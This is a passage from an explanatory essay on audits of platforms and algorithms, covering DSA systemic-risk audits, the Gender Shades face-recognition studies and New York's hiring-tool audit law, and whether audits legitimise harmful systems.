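Auditors withhold opinions on the most contested duties. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) describes guidance from an industry group that includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG. In many cases, the guidance advises auditors not to judge a duty if the European Commission is already investigating the platform over it. The stated reason is that the Commission may have evidence the auditor hasn't seen, but Albert thinks auditors also fear legal trouble if the Commission later disagrees with them.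 In the first round of audits, AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok received no opinion on parts of their systemic-risk duties because of Commission investigations.

When auditors did judge those duties, they mostly checked procedure, asking whether a platform had a documented process for assessing risk and had linked each risk to a measure against it. For example, platforms must assess risks before they launch a feature that could have a "critical impact". At least three auditors recommended clearer policies on when to do this, but none of them said that a particular launch had needed an assessment.

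Auditors can also interpret the same duty differently without anyone noticing. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compares how auditors checked eight platforms' compliance with the rule on influencers' disclosure of advertising. All eight platforms passed, although the auditors had interpreted the rule differently and some had tested it more rigorously than others.

### What the platforms and the Commission did next

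In the first round, only X's auditor, FTI Consulting, judged the duties under investigation, and it found that X had broken some of them. X had not properly assessed how its recommendation algorithms, moderation and advertising contributed to systemic risks. X told FTI Consulting that it had made a separate assessment of risks from its use of data, but did not produce it.

X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, arguing that the Commission might reach a different conclusion. It then hired another auditor, BDO, which belongs to the industry group and followed the group's guidance. According to KPMG, X received no negative opinion on any individual duty in the second round, but the overall opinion was still negative because of the many investigations.

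X may have had other reasons for changing auditors, and the law allows it. But the change meant that an unfavourable finding disappeared from the latest report without any sign that X had fixed the problem. Of the 19 platforms in the first round, only X and AliExpress changed auditors, so auditors do not usually lose a client over a critical report.

Compliance with some duties improved. KPMG found no negative opinions on recommendation systems in 2025 and far fewer on manipulative design than before. But 43 per cent of the reports were negative on the duty to promptly tell people who report content what the platform decided and how to challenge the decision. The audits may have prompted some of the improvements, but the platforms were also under investigation and had had another year to build their systems.

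By KPMG's count in January 2026, the Commission had sent 58 requests for information and opened 15 investigations. Three had ended, two with binding commitments from the platform and one with a €120 million fine for X in December 2025 for breaching transparency rules. The Commission had opened the X investigation in December 2023, almost a year before the first audits came out, so an audit did not prompt it. Albert notes that audits can still add to the facts the Commission considers.

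### Gender Shades and the effect of naming companies

The best-known case of companies fixing a fault after an audit involved no legal duty. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries to test commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. Every program misclassified fewer than 1 per cent of lighter-skinned men but between a fifth and a third of darker-skinned women.

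Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and published the results in 2019 in *Actionable Auditing*. They added Amazon and Kairos, which were not named in the first audit.

| Company | Errors on darker-skinned women, first audit | Errors in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
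| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies named in the first audit released new versions within seven months of its publication. The second audit also checked the companies' claims. IBM had reported an error rate of about 3.5 per cent for darker-skinned women when it tested its new version on a similar set of faces, but Raji and Buolamwini measured 17 per cent on their own set.

The pattern suggests that publicity helped, but it does not isolate the audit's effect. The first round did not measure Amazon or Kairos, so nobody knows how much they improved without being named. If Amazon's error rate was 45 per cent then, it fell by about 14 points without Amazon being named, and most of Microsoft's 19-point drop might also have happened without the audit. If the rate was 31 per cent all along, the evidence that the audit worked would be much stronger. The companies also differed in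 size, skill and customers, and the choice of which to name was not random.

The named companies also knew what the test looked like, so they could have improved their programs more on portraits of politicians than on the darker, blurrier pictures that customers often use. A new set of photographs would have helped show whether the improvement was general or limited to such portraits.

### Whether audits legitimise harmful systems

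Critics argue that an audit can do harm by making a bad system look respectable. New York provides some evidence for this. Gerchick and colleagues quote a vendor's claim that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the published version of the audit did not show how many applicants were in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. Dunham describes employers who ask a vendor for an audit, see that the tool passed and do not investigate further.

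False reassurance from an audit does net harm only if it displaces better checks. Suppose 100 employers use a biased tool, and 30 of them would find the bias through their own tests. A weak audit reveals it to 20. If the other 80 then stop testing, the number who know of the bias falls from 30 to 20. If all 100 keep testing, and the audit and the employers' tests miss faults independently, the number rises to 44. The studies of Local Law 144 did not measure which case is closer to the truth. Wright and colleagues conclude that the law makes it impossible for researchers to tell whether it is reducing or increasing discrimination.

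Defenders of audits blame weak standards and sanctions. That explains most of what went wrong in New York, where better rules could have prevented random scores, unexplained pooling and missing reports. Gerchick and colleagues propose requiring employers to register an audit with the enforcing agency before they use a tool, and requiring the agency to keep every report in a public archive. They also want auditors to show how much missing data could change the results, and to test the cut-offs employers actually use.

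New York's sanctions are weak mainly because employers are unlikely to face them. If an employer without an audit has a 1 per cent chance of receiving the maximum fine for a year-long violation, its expected cost is $5,475, which may be less than the price of an audit. Fines also would not help rejected applicants. A useful remedy would require the employer to suspend or repair a tool with an unexplained disparity and reconsider the applicants it rejected.

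At present, people who want a remedy have to go to court. Derek Mobley, a Black job seeker, sued the software company Workday in 2023, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability, after employers that used its products rejected him more than 100 times. According to Dunham, the judge has ruled that Workday can count as an employer under federal law because it does screening that its clients would otherwise do themselves. The ruling reaches further than Local Law 144, which puts duties on employers but not on vendors. But the case was still undecided three years after Mobley filed it.

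If New York set a pass mark and made employers withdraw any tool with a ratio below 0.8, employers would have more reason to look for an auditor who could find data that produced 0.81. In Gujarat, pollution auditors reported suspiciously many readings just inside the legal limit until researchers changed who chose and paid them. New York would need similar protections before anyone could trust a pass mark.

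Heavy sanctions have not been enough to make audits thorough in Europe. The European Commission can fine a platform up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover, yet auditors have mostly checked paperwork and avoided the questions under investigation. The size of the possible fines may even have made auditors more cautious. They also had no settled benchmark for deciding whether a platform had done enough about a systemic risk. Auditors in Illinois could face the same difficulty from 2028, when they start judging developers of frontier models.

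Better standards would not answer all of the critics' objections, because a system can meet a fair standard and still do harm. A face-analysis program that works equally well on Black women is fairer to them as customers, but the improved accuracy could also help the police surveil them. Gender Shades measured accuracy, which could not settle whether the police should use such software.

The audits gave campaigners evidence in the argument over face recognition. In June 2020, IBM said it would stop selling general-purpose face recognition, and Amazon suspended police use of its product for a year. Both decisions came during mass protests over the police killing of George Floyd, so it is impossible to say how much the audits contributed. Neither company withdrew because of a failed test, and by then IBM's and Microsoft's programs had become much more accurate on the test that made the audits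 famous.
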